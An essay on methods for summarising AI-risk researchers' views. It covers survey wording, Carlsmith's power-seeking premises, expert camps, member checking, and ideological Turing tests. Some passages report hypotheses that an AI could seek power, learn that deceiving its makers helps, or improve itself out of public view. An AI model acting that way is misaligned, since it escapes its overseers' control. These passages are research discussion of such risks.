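Writers can get a survey question's wording wrong even when they are discussing how wording affects answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but it defines the earlier milestone as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues never used that definition in this survey. The substituted definition makes the gap look quite reasonable, since matching a typical human in most professions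 is far easier than outperforming everyone in all of them.

A similar problem arose with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also gave the 2026 forecasts. Its members estimated what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability experts gave to rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that these are different quantities. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23%, and a reader would think she gave rapid progress nearly a one in four chance. A comment under the institute's post *Introducing LEAP* reports that the institute then corrected its wording.

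Some results hold across different wordings. AI Impacts asked about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The question with the 10% median was about people being unable to control AI. That is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than AI causing extinction for any reason, which got 5%. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. An analyst can still safely report that the median AI author puts the chance of something like extinction at 5% or more, as long as the report keeps the words "something like", because some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

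### Decomposition

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split an argument for AI risk into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, act strategically and outdo humans at important tasks | 65% |
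| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that sometimes do | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also published the views of reviewers, whose estimates ranged from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than 77%. The highest was from Nate Soares of MIRI, who objected that splitting the argument into so many steps biases the answer downwards.

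Six premises at 80% each show how this could happen. Someone who says 80% six times sounds confident in the argument, but

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

If respondents really thought each of six premises was 95% likely but said 80% because it seemed more modest, their combined probability would have fallen from 74% to 26%, even though no single answer would have looked strange.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true, however closely they depend on one another, as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. This condition is hard to follow. Suppose the premises are either all true or all false, with an 80% chance that they are all true. The first premise should then get 80% and the other five 100%, which gives a product of 80%. A forecaster who considers each premise on its own will give all six 80% and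 get 26%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for underestimating an event's probability by splitting it into stages and multiplying estimates that are too low. His example was a 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, but a single result proves little, because events with a 2% chance should happen about one time in fifty. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so 50% was too low for the sixth.

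The product also covers only one route to catastrophe. If AI could cause a catastrophe even with one of the six premises false, for example because people used it to seize power, the total risk is higher than the product. Carlsmith was estimating the risk from power-seeking systems by 2070, so an analyst who reported the 5% as Carlsmith's probability of any AI catastrophe would have changed his claim.

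An analyst can also break survival, rather than catastrophe, into steps. If six things have to go right and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, humanity has a 26% chance of surviving and a 74% chance of catastrophe. Some participants in the adversarial collaboration thought this way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's account of its own position began with "non-extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely". The sceptics' account of the concerned position left this point out, although the organisers judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. If an analyst had asked everyone for probabilities on Carlsmith's premises, the difference in how the groups set up the calculation would also have been absent from the results.

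Listing the ways something could happen can raise people's estimates of how likely it is. In a 1994 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people for the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other people estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. An analyst who lists ways for AI to go wrong may therefore get higher totals than one who lists conditions that a catastrophe has to meet.

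Decomposition is still useful despite these problems, because comparing Carlsmith's and Soares's answers premise by premise can show why they disagree, which their overall estimates of 5% and 77% cannot. It seems best to ask for the overall probability before showing anyone the premises, and then to ask for the probability of each premise. If someone says 40% overall but their premise probabilities multiply to 10%, the analyst should show them both numbers and ask which they would change.

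### Camps

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and concluded that they fall into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

To write the questions, Field had Claude pick out the main objections in 42 of Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers. The nine most common became statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which respondents rated from 1 to 5. Field then looked for correlations between the ratings. Of the five statements with the strongest correlations, three express the tool view: that AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other two express the agent view, that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control,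 and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

These are clusters of statements, which needn't correspond to clusters of people. Height and shoe size are strongly correlated, but people don't divide into separate tall and short groups. Field's correlations could likewise arise if most experts were somewhere in the middle. Field's diagram also includes links as weak as a correlation of 0.25, at which one rating accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

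Many respondents seem to fall between the tool view and the agent view. Before reading anything, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, which belongs to the tool view, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, which belongs to the agent view. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, because someone can think that a risk gets too much attention but still deserves some.

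A few respondents may also have strengthened the pattern. Only about 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, and their reported averages are all exact sevenths, which suggests there were seven of them. Most came through the fellowship that funded the study. They strongly rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A handful of extreme answers can raise a correlation in a sample this small. The three groups hardly differed on whether AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, a question that ought to divide the camps, with averages of 3.71, 3.35 and 3.36.

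A third camp would have been hard to detect with Field's statements, because they came from objections interviewees raised when Gates presented them with arguments for existential risk. Most of the statements therefore measure how someone reacts to those arguments. The clearest exception, that some AIs may have welfare that people should care about, got 57% agreement and had little connection with the other answers. If the survey had contained four statements about AI welfare instead of one, they might well have formed their own cluster.

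Some respondents used the free-text questions to describe concerns that no statement covered. One wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another worried about slow harms to society, such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. If they took catastrophic risks from AI to mean rogue AI, both might agree that these risks are overstated, and they would then look like members of the tool camp. Field acknowledges that the statements were limited to the most popular objections in the interviews.

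Journalists and commentators, who weren't working from these objections, usually find more camps. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) separates people who fear far-future risks, people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes already do, and people interested in profit and national security. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) counts "at least three extremes": people who want to ward off doomsday; Marc Andreessen, who wants everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can"; and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, who is firmly negative about the industry. Andreessen and Whittaker both dismiss talk of an AI apocalypse, so they would probably have answered several of Field's statements similarly.

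More factions have appeared since. In a June interview with Qureshi (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun described "AI populists", who see AI as one more way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. In the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres. Someone could hold this view whether they thought of AI as a tool or an agent.

These guides don't show that Field should have found three camps, or five. Their authors chose the camps by judgement, and they covered investors, politicians and protesters as well as researchers. There may be few populists among people who publish machine learning papers. The guides also often sort people by what they want to happen, which can differ from what they believe. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* gives the example of an AI bill that united Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren. Few analysts would group those two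 together when reconstructing their worldviews, even though doing so would make sense for predicting a vote.

Field's result supports the narrower claim that experts who expect AI to remain a tool also tend to think that people can turn it off and that the risks are overstated. To claim there are two worldviews, an analyst would need statements about a wider range of concerns, and a method that groups the respondents and tests whether two groups fit the responses better than one or three.

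### Categories

An analyst's choice of categories can rule out overlap between groups of texts before the analyst reads any of them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared research in AI ethics and AI safety by drawing up separate lists of the risks each field discusses, with 60 categories for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them labelled every paper twice, first with only its own field's list and then with both lists together.

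Suppose an ethics paper describes how people trick a chatbot into writing abuse about a colleague. A coder with only the ethics list would have to label it something like "online harassment", and the paper would seem to have nothing in common with safety research. If the coder could also use the safety list, they could choose "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Separate lists could never show that the two fields were working on the same problem, however many such papers there were.

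In the combined lists, ethics papers appeared under safety categories and safety papers under ethics categories for risks such as opaque models, poor benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Both fields also study how to learn what people value and get AI systems to act on it, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call perhaps the most striking overlap among the remedies.

But a combined list can make two fields look more alike than they are. When writing about explanation, ethics researchers tend to ask whether a person refused a loan can understand and challenge the decision, while safety researchers more often ask what is happening inside the model. Both kinds of paper could get the same label. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe these differences in their text, but a reader who saw only the chart of overlaps would miss them.

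A shared label doesn't show whether researchers agree, either. Among the few papers that seriously discuss both fields, 59 try to join the fields' concerns and 32 attack the opposing field. About 31% of each group deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. Researchers seem to cooperate and clash over the same subject. By contrast, a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with technical robustness, but none of the papers in the other two groups do. The combined list helps an analyst find where researchers might disagree, but someone then has to read the papers to see whether they do.

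### Premises everyone on the map accepts

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew their 2019 diagram of key hypotheses in AI alignment for colleagues, so they left out premises that seemed uncontroversial within the field. These included the premises that an AI system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, and that people will use AI in settings where a failure could be catastrophic. They also included only ideas that they found plausible and that concerned AI systems working against humans.

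Leaving out shared premises makes sense for a conversation between two alignment researchers, but many outsiders disagree with those premises. The young Yudkowsky would have rejected the first one, because he trusted a superintelligence to do what is right. Some of Gates's interviewees relied on tests to catch problems in time. The diagram's questions cover neither objection, although either may be the main reason a person isn't worried.

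An analyst who used the diagram to compare such a person with an alignment researcher would find smaller differences and might mistake them for the cause of the disagreement. One question in the diagram is whether today's machine learning methods can reach human level. Field asked this too, and safety researchers agreed much more than academics did, with averages of 3.57 and 2.40. An academic who says no does disagree with the safety researchers. But if she also thinks an intelligent machine would naturally be benevolent, she could change her mind about the methods and still be no more worried.

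The omissions are easy to spot because the diagram's makers listed examples of them and explained how they chose what to include. Without that list, a reader might have concluded that everyone who thinks about AI accepts the omitted premises.

### Testing the frame

A framing effect isn't automatically a mistake, because these studies need some framing. Nobody can give a useful probability for a catastrophe without a definition or a date, and a diagram with every premise in it would be no easier to use than the writing it was meant to summarise. The 2100 question is a good one for someone deciding what to fund in this decade. But a result can mislead when the analyst or a reader repeats it without its framing. It also matters how much the result depends on the framing, which an analyst can check.

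The most useful check is to apply a second set of questions or categories, chosen before the results come in. AI Impacts found early on that answers depended on the wording, and has kept the alternative versions in every later survey. With thousands of respondents, it can give each version to a random group. A study of twelve alignment researchers can't do this, because two groups of six would differ by chance. The analyst can instead ask all twelve for the probability of catastrophe both by 2100 and over a thousand years, or ask about both catastrophe and the conditions for avoiding it, and vary the order from person to person. If someone's answers conflict, their explanation will probably be more informative than either answer. For texts, a coder can relabel a sample using a codebook written by someone from another camp.

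Analysts should ask open questions before choosing their categories, just as interviewers should ask them before closed ones. Field's statements came from the part of the conversations in which people were responding to Gates's arguments. Answers to an open question about what worries people, asked before any argument, would have been a better source. After drafting categories from such answers, the analyst can test them on a new batch. If a quarter of the new answers end up under "other", the categories need more work. This test would have revealed the concerns about corporations and slow social harms that two respondents wrote about, while there was still time to add a statement.

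The analyst should also keep a record of rejected questions, noting who suggested each one and why it was dropped. Some will have been too vague to answer, like the broader definition of existential catastrophe that the Forecasting Research Institute tried to write and gave up on. Others will have seemed too obvious or too silly to ask, and the analyst should reconsider these, because one camp may deny what the other finds obvious. If nearly all the rejected questions came from one side, the analyst has probably framed the disagreements from the other side's point of view.

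## Asking subjects to correct the summary

In subject review, the analyst shows subjects a reconstruction of their views and asks them to correct it before publication. Subjects can sometimes spot in a minute a mistake that two careful coders would both miss. Koçak and colleagues skipped subject review in their podcast study, as do most people who summarise alignment researchers.

Qualitative researchers call this practice member checking. *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* lists several forms of it, including returning transcripts, inviting comments on preliminary results and discussing the findings with participants. Subjects checking a transcript only have to recognise their own words, but those checking a summary have to decide whether it correctly states what they believe and why they believe it.

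A researcher's place on a map of fifty people is harder for her to check, because it depends on the other forty-nine. She might accept every sentence about herself and still not know whether she belongs nearer to Paul Christiano or to Eliezer Yudkowsky, since she can't tell whether the analyst has understood either of them. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* raises this objection to member checking in general, arguing that participants are often badly prepared to judge results that combine many people's answers and leave out the context.

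### What people change in their transcripts

The most detailed figures come from health policy. For *Interviewee Transcript Review*, Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009) emailed transcripts to 51 officials, health system leaders, experts and campaigners they had interviewed about cancer screening in Canada. One researcher had already checked each transcript against the recording. The interviewees had two weeks to send corrections, and 22 replied. Six had nothing to change, and the other 16 made 342 changes in total.

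| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| Corrected a transcription error or filled a gap | 39 |
| Supplied a detail they couldn't recall in the interview | 11 |
| Corrected a detail they had given | 6 |
| Reworded something without changing its meaning | 204 |
| Removed a statement | 39 |
| Added a statement | 43 |

Only about one change in six corrected or completed a fact, and 60% were rewordings. Hagens and colleagues concluded that the review did little to improve the transcripts' accuracy. Most of the revised transcripts no longer recorded exactly what the person had said.

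An analyst of worldviews would worry most about the removals. Seven people removed statements, mostly opinions, and two of them removed particularly important or controversial ones. Under the study's ethics rules, the researchers then couldn't use the removed statements. An employee of an AI company may say in an interview that her employer's safety plan won't work, then cut the remark because she fears for her job, even though she still believes it.

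Hagens and colleagues could compare a transcript with a recording but not with what the interviewee believed, so it is hard to say whether the other changes made the interviews more accurate or only more agreeable to the interviewees. A reworded answer may be closer to someone's real view because they have had time to think, or it may just sound better. Either way, it is a second statement with a later date, so the analyst should keep the first one too if the subject allows it. Comparing revised transcripts with unrevised ones can also mislead, since a researcher may seem the more careful thinker only because she had a second try.

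Smaller studies report far fewer changes. *Experiences of cancer care during COVID-19* mentions only two requests for changes after the researchers returned transcripts of 16 interviews. In *I Was Having My Midlife Fat Crisis*, a study of home exercise, every participant confirmed the transcript, and only one transcript needed minor amendments. For *A snapshot on a journey from frustration to readiness*, a study of public health staff in Ireland, researchers sent eight participants their own quotations, grouped under the themes the researchers had found. Five confirmed the interpretation without corrections, and three didn't reply.

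These researchers may have done their work well, or their participants may have skimmed what they were asked to check. Some participants in the Canadian study admitted that they hadn't read their transcripts carefully because of the length. In a 2017 review, David Thomas found little evidence that member checks improve research findings.

One of the two requests in the cancer study came from a patient who wanted the researchers to give more emphasis to her fears about COVID, though she wasn't saying they had got anything wrong. This suggests that subjects can help correct a summary's emphasis. A summary can be right in every sentence but wrong about which reason matters most, and the subject is usually the best person to notice.

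### Soares on other people's plans

Nate Soares of MIRI expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment does not. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he reviewed about a dozen proposals and argued that most don't address this problem. For most of the proposals, he wrote a short dialogue between himself and an imaginary version of a researcher. He warned that the imaginary versions were not the real people and that he had probably misunderstood some proposals.

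In a footnote, Soares says he showed a few of the dialogues to the people concerned. This delayed the post, and he had other posts to publish, so he didn't ask most of the people and hoped they would correct him in the comments.

Several subjects corrected Soares's summary of their views. His post represented Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah with one imaginary character, who tells Soares, "So I don't see why you're worried." Both objected to this line in the comments. Ngo was worried for the same reasons as Soares and gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%, but didn't see why Soares was so confident. Shah wrote, "I'm worried too!" They disagreed with Soares about how likely the problem was, but in the dialogue this became a disagreement about whether there was anything to worry about.

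The imaginary John Wentworth says he now spends most of his time trying to describe human values and only occasionally works on the mathematics of how minds form concepts, which Soares thought promising. The real Wentworth replied that human values had come up in one conversation and had never taken much of his time. He was mostly studying how minds and AI systems represent abstractions, which sounds very close to the work Soares praised. The mistake also affected Soares's overview of the field, which lists Wentworth's approach as one that nobody was spending much time on.

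Christiano objected to an implicit premise that Soares had attributed to his organisation's plan, which was to find ways to make an AI system reveal what it knows. Soares wrote that the plan seemed to assume that AI systems gain most of their abilities through gradient descent, the gradual adjustment by which developers train them. Christiano answered that he often thought and wrote about other sources of new abilities, and listed four. He may be wrong to think his methods can cope with them, but Soares would then need to argue that the methods fail, rather than say that Christiano had overlooked the problem.

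Soares also criticised a paper on truthful AI for missing the hard part of alignment. One of its authors replied that training an AI to be truthful was not in itself a plan for solving the central problems, and that the paper was "doing a different thing". The author was denying that the paper belonged on the list, so better wording in the dialogue wouldn't have met the objection.

Soares had taken more care with Stuart Armstrong, whose published writing he couldn't understand. He showed that section to Armstrong and a colleague, Rebecca Gorman, who asked him to use their words instead of his paraphrases. He did, but then summed up their project as getting AI systems "to ask for labels on ambiguous data". Armstrong commented that this was a minor part of the work and he had repeatedly tried to play it down. So even accurate quotations that the subject has approved can come with a misleading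 summary.

Soares noticed that his approach gave the people he thought he understood less chance to correct him. Analysts should probably give those people more chance, since an analyst will ask about a confusing view anyway but may never think to ask about one that seems clear. Soares had felt able to write lines for Ngo, Shah and Wentworth, and all three found mistakes in them.

Public comments can correct a summary quickly. In the same thread, Wentworth summarised Christiano's research method, in what he called an uncharitable way, and took "concrete" to mean something like "formalised". Christiano explained that he meant being able to discuss specific examples of a failure, and Wentworth basically accepted this. But comments come only from people who see the post and have time to answer it. The post also still contains the imaginary Wentworth's lines, so anyone who quotes them without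 reading the comments will repeat the mistake.

### Karnofsky on Soares

Eight months later, Soares was the subject of a summary by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had been writing a series on AI risk for his blog, *Cold Takes*, and Soares told him that the drafts left out a key difficulty. They discussed it at length on Slack. Karnofsky then wrote the summary in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), and they revised it together until both were reasonably happy with it. Karnofsky thinks they spent more time on the summary than on the discussion.

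In the summary, Soares argues that an AI can't make real progress in alignment research unless it has habits such as gaining resources, removing obstacles and rethinking its own goals. These habits are dangerous unless the AI also reliably avoids actions that its makers would obviously reject, such as releasing a bioweapon. Soares thinks an AI would learn the habits long before it learned to avoid such actions in unfamiliar situations. Karnofsky thinks this could happen but considers it much less likely than Soares does.

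Soares reviewed the whole post before publication, and Karnofsky included his assessments in it. Karnofsky begins two sections by saying that he is describing Soares's view, not his own. Soares "broadly" endorses both sections but adds that he wouldn't use the same words in quite the same ways. Readers therefore know that the reasoning is Soares's, even though Karnofsky chose some of the words.

Soares explains in one of his comments that he is very confident AI will end in disaster because he sees many separate ways for things to go wrong, of which this argument describes only one. Refuting it would therefore reassure him much less than a reader might expect. Without the comment, a careful reader could easily have thought that his confidence in disaster depended on the argument, since Karnofsky reports that Soares is about 85% confident in it.

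Karnofsky and Soares still disagreed after the review. Karnofsky believed that an AI could do excellent alignment research without much reflection on its goals, and that a realistic amount of training might teach it to avoid obviously dangerous actions. He suggested that Soares should change his mind if AI systems that still seemed silly in many ways wrote good alignment papers. Soares doubted that this would give a clear signal, because he thought people had often been optimistic about hopeless work. Soares had reviewed the post, but it still included Karnofsky's blunt statement that he didn't trust Soares to have thought about the question as well as Soares believed.

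The post explains Soares's reasons more fully than Karnofsky's. A reader who reviewed it later could restate both positions but wasn't sure why Karnofsky thought an AI could easily learn to avoid catastrophic actions. Analysts who are party to a dispute could ask a third person to check whether their own side is clear.

The two cases aren't a fair test of subject review. Karnofsky had one subject, who was willing to spend a lot of time on the summary, while Soares covered about a dozen proposals in one post. But most of the corrections to Soares's post were short, and several of the researchers could probably have made theirs in a few minutes before he published it.

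### Statements by opponents

When opponents write a statement together, each side can correct the other's account of its views. The joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025 began at a two-day workshop that July. Some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* tried to find strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who had written neither text, drafted a list of agreements from his conversations with both sides. The others then rewrote it several times, until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

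A joint text is excellent evidence of what both sides accept, but it tends towards wording that everyone can sign. For example, both sides think it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems will outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for three leading models. People with very different probability estimates could sign this, as they could the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Both sides also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this because they don't expect it to arrive so soon, and they say their view would have failed if it did.

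The last of the eleven agreements is that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves out of public view, would be bad. Beneath it, the two sides note that they disagree about whether automating AI research would cause one. In a separate essay for the AI Futures Project, the *AI 2027* side calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic" and explains that it is about this kind of self-improvement. The joint statement includes the disagreement, but readers who saw only its eleven headings would miss it.

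A footnote to the same agreement quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that they are more likely to be wrong about their whole thesis if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement. This footnote may be more useful to an analyst than the agreement itself. The two have also said that self-improvement is not a crux for them, so an analyst could ask how much it would change their minds.

### What approval is worth

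Subjects may correct a summary of their old view to match their present one. During 2025, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo pushed back his median date for strong AGI. If an analyst had written that he expected it in 2028 and asked him that November whether this was right, he could reasonably have said no, even though he had thought so in April. The analyst has to ask separately what the subject thought then and what they think now. If a subject's memory conflicts with what they wrote at the time, the text is normally the better evidence of the earlier view.

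People may also approve a summary to avoid an argument. Critics of member checking point to the difference in power between researchers and participants. Well-known alignment researchers seem willing to say that someone has misunderstood them, but a junior researcher may hesitate to correct a summary written by someone who funds her work.

Some subjects never reply. In the Canadian study, 29 of the 51 didn't, even though they had already spent most of an hour being interviewed. An analyst can't assume that they were satisfied. If the reconstruction relies on published writing, a refusal doesn't have to stop the project, since nobody needs permission to summarise an essay. Interviews are different, because the subject may have agreed to speak only on condition that they could withdraw remarks. In *Interviewee Transcript Review as a tool to improve data quality*, Rowlands (2021) uses interviews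 with 40 people about official reviews of domestic homicides to consider whether offering interviewees the chance to review their transcripts can make sensitive research possible.

Another objection is that subjects correct the sentences in front of them but seldom question the framing. If the analyst asks a researcher whether her probability of extinction by 2100 is 5%, she will probably correct the number before she objects to the date. The researcher who wrote the truthful AI paper objected to the framing, but only after publication.

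Soares had objected to Karnofsky's framing earlier, when the article was still a draft. In notes later published as *Truth and advantage*, he argued that Karnofsky's list of reasons why AI safety is hard to measure left out a big problem. An AI that is good at finding useful facts will tend to find the ones its makers don't want it to use, including the fact that deceiving them would sometimes help. According to Soares, Karnofsky replied that this was somewhat beside his point, and little of it reached the final article. Karnofsky was entitled to choose his article's subject, but his readers would not have known about the objection if the two men hadn't later discussed it and published the results.

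People find it easier to question an analyst's categories when they are shown the categories instead of a finished text. *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, a study of Indigenous people's experiences in British Columbia, invited six of its interviewees to help with the analysis, using coloured paper and markers to lay out the ideas and the connections between them. The researchers then revised concepts that didn't match the participants' experience and merged some that overlapped. This would be harder with alignment researchers from opposing camps, who might want incompatible categories. The analyst would have to choose between the categories, but would know each camp's objections.

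### A review procedure

Before the first interview, the analyst should tell subjects what they will be able to check and whether they can withdraw a remark. They can correct any statement of their views, but they can't veto the analyst's criticism of those views.

After drafting the summary, the analyst sends each subject a page or two, with every claim next to the passage that supports it and the date of that passage. Inferred claims should stand out, because subjects can help most with these. Hagens and colleagues recommend putting specific questions to particular people instead of sending everyone a full transcript, and the same applies to summaries. "Is this accurate?" invites a quick yes. These questions are harder to answer without reading:

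1. "Which is closer to your view: that models will probably deceive their testers, or that they could? Or is it neither?"
2. "We think your argument also depends on this claim, which we couldn't find in your writing. Do you accept it?"
3. "Which of these reasons matters most to you, and is anything more important missing?"
4. "Did you believe this when you wrote it, and do you believe it now?"
5. "Here are the questions and categories we used for everyone. Which of them would you change?"

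Two weeks is a reasonable deadline, and it didn't seriously delay Hagens and colleagues. The analyst can send one reminder and then publish the summary with a note that the subject didn't reply. An analyst studying fifty people can't spend as long on each as Karnofsky and Soares spent on one argument, but can put the short questions to everyone and keep longer exchanges for the few whose views affect the main conclusions.

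The analyst should also log every change. For Vera, the invented researcher who suspects that racing between AI companies will lead to a serious accident, part of the log might look like this:

| Draft | Vera's reply | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Vera predicts a serious accident before 2040 | "I only suspect it." | Corrects the draft, since her text supports her |
| Less testing makes accidents more likely (inferred) | "Yes, obviously." | Marks the claim as confirmed in review, with the date |
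| Racing companies cut back on testing | "I've stopped believing that." | Keeps it as her earlier view and adds the new one |
| Vera says nothing about governments | "They'll step in after the first accident." | Adds this as a new statement, not as part of the old argument |
| Vera belongs with the pessimists | "I'm not a pessimist." | Explains the label, and keeps it only if it still seems right |

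If the analyst keeps the label, the published summary should include Vera's objection in her own words next to it. A note might read: "We group Vera with the pessimists because she suspects there will be a serious accident. She rejects the label because she thinks people would recover from such an accident." Readers can then decide whether Vera and the analyst disagree about her views or only about the word "pessimist".

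## Testing whether a reconstruction is accurate

A subject may approve a summary to avoid an argument, or because the analyst has given a better reason for the subject's view than the subject had. People also approve summaries that would fit almost anyone. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed them all the same character sketch, presented as their individual result. He had put it together largely from an astrology book. On average, the students rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5.

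Many alignment researchers would probably accept the summary "She thinks advanced AI could be very dangerous but sees promise in some current research" as a description of their own views. A better test would rule out such a general summary. Analysts can try to pass for someone who holds the view, predict the researcher's answers to questions before seeing them, or check whether a second analyst reaches the same result from the same texts.

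### The ideological Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version in a post for Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman had said that liberals could explain what conservatives think, but that conservatives couldn't do the reverse. To test this, Caplan would join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

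The judges come from the side the impostor is imitating, because they are most likely to notice a mistake. One of Caplan's readers suspected that a liberal pretending to be a conservative would find it much easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives. Caplan also thought the test should compare people in the same field. An engineer who can't imitate a decision theorist may just not know any decision theory.

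To test a reconstruction of a camp's worldview, an analyst could answer five questions as a member would, while five real members answer the same questions. Someone else removes the names and shuffles the answers. Other members of the camp judge which are real, without knowing how many are imitations. The analyst passes if the judges accept the imitation about as often as the real answers. In a field as small as alignment, the judges may recognise their friends' prose and identify the analyst's answers by elimination, so it would help to have someone rewrite all the answers in the same plain style.

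Ordinary people are surprisingly good at writing as their political opponents. For Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans, and about half of them were pretending to belong to the other party. Another 746 people guessed which statements were real, and earned more money for guessing well. Neither Democrats nor Republicans could tell real members of their own party from fake ones.

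Readers were no better at judging their own party's statements than the other party's, so the statements probably didn't require much inside knowledge. A statistical model sorted about 70% of the statements correctly, which means the fakes differed from the real ones in ways that readers missed. One commenter objected that anybody can write "I am a Republican", and that a proper test would let the judges ask questions, as Caplan's would have.

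In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 people in Britain for three reasons that someone on their own side of an issue might give, and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how strongly they agreed with each reason, from 1 to 7, without knowing which side its author was on. An imitation passed if a rater from the imitated side gave it at least the average rating, rounded to the nearest whole number, that this side gave its own reasons.

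| Writers | Side they imitated | Average rating of imitations | Average rating of real reasons | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.46 | 4.49 | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 5.81 | 6.00 | 71% |
| Against Covid vaccines | For | 5.21 | 5.96 | 54% |
| For Covid vaccines | Against | 5.00 | 5.57 | 54% |
| Brexit Leavers | Remainers | 4.88 | 5.12 | 64% |
| Brexit Remainers | Leavers | 4.97 | 5.23 | 66% |

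The vegans' result depended heavily on the pass mark. Non-vegans gave one another's reasons for not being vegan an average rating of only 4.49. This rounds down to 4, which means "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan could pass with a reason that left non-vegans indifferent. When Brand and colleagues required a rating of at least "agree", only 32% of the vegans' imitations passed.

Before anyone rated the reasons, the researchers rewrote them all in the first person and removed the insults. One writer had described opponents of vaccination as "idiots" who think they will become magnetic, and the edited version read "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". This editing makes the test easier to pass, since contempt would have given many writers away, but it also makes the test more about reasons than tone. People who often read about the issue or discussed it with opponents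 were no more likely to pass, so an analyst shouldn't assume that ten years of reading alignment blogs is enough to reconstruct a researcher's views accurately.

One experiment had less encouraging results. For *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans asked supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the American health care law, to describe the most common arguments on both sides. Both groups had limited ability to imitate their opponents or to spot imitations, and the imitations tended to be less extreme than the real arguments. Politically sophisticated people were better at describing their own side's arguments, but not the other side's. Analysts who soften a startling prediction to make its author sound reasonable may be making the same mistake.

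Because the results vary so much with the topic and the pass mark, it would be wise to include a deliberately poor imitation, perhaps written by someone who has read only one newspaper article about the camp. If the judges accept that too, their acceptance of the analyst's version is little evidence that it is accurate.

### Imitating a style and stating the reasons

In Econlib's *How to Make Me Lose an Ideological Turing Test*, Caplan lists things that would give him away. He is bad at faking moods such as ambivalence and angst, and some questions require a keen ear for how a subculture talks. Either could make him fail the test even if he understood liberals' reasons perfectly well. Someone could also pass without that understanding, since people can parrot an argument they don't understand, as one reader of Caplan's original post pointed out.

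Suppose an analyst answers questions as Eliezer Yudkowsky might, often mentioning pivotal acts and the "first critical try". The analyst thinks Yudkowsky's main worry is a lack of time, when it is that weaker systems are a poor guide to dangerous ones. Nobody would notice this mistake from the vocabulary, but a judge would reveal it by asking how much a treaty that delayed dangerous AI by fifty years would help.

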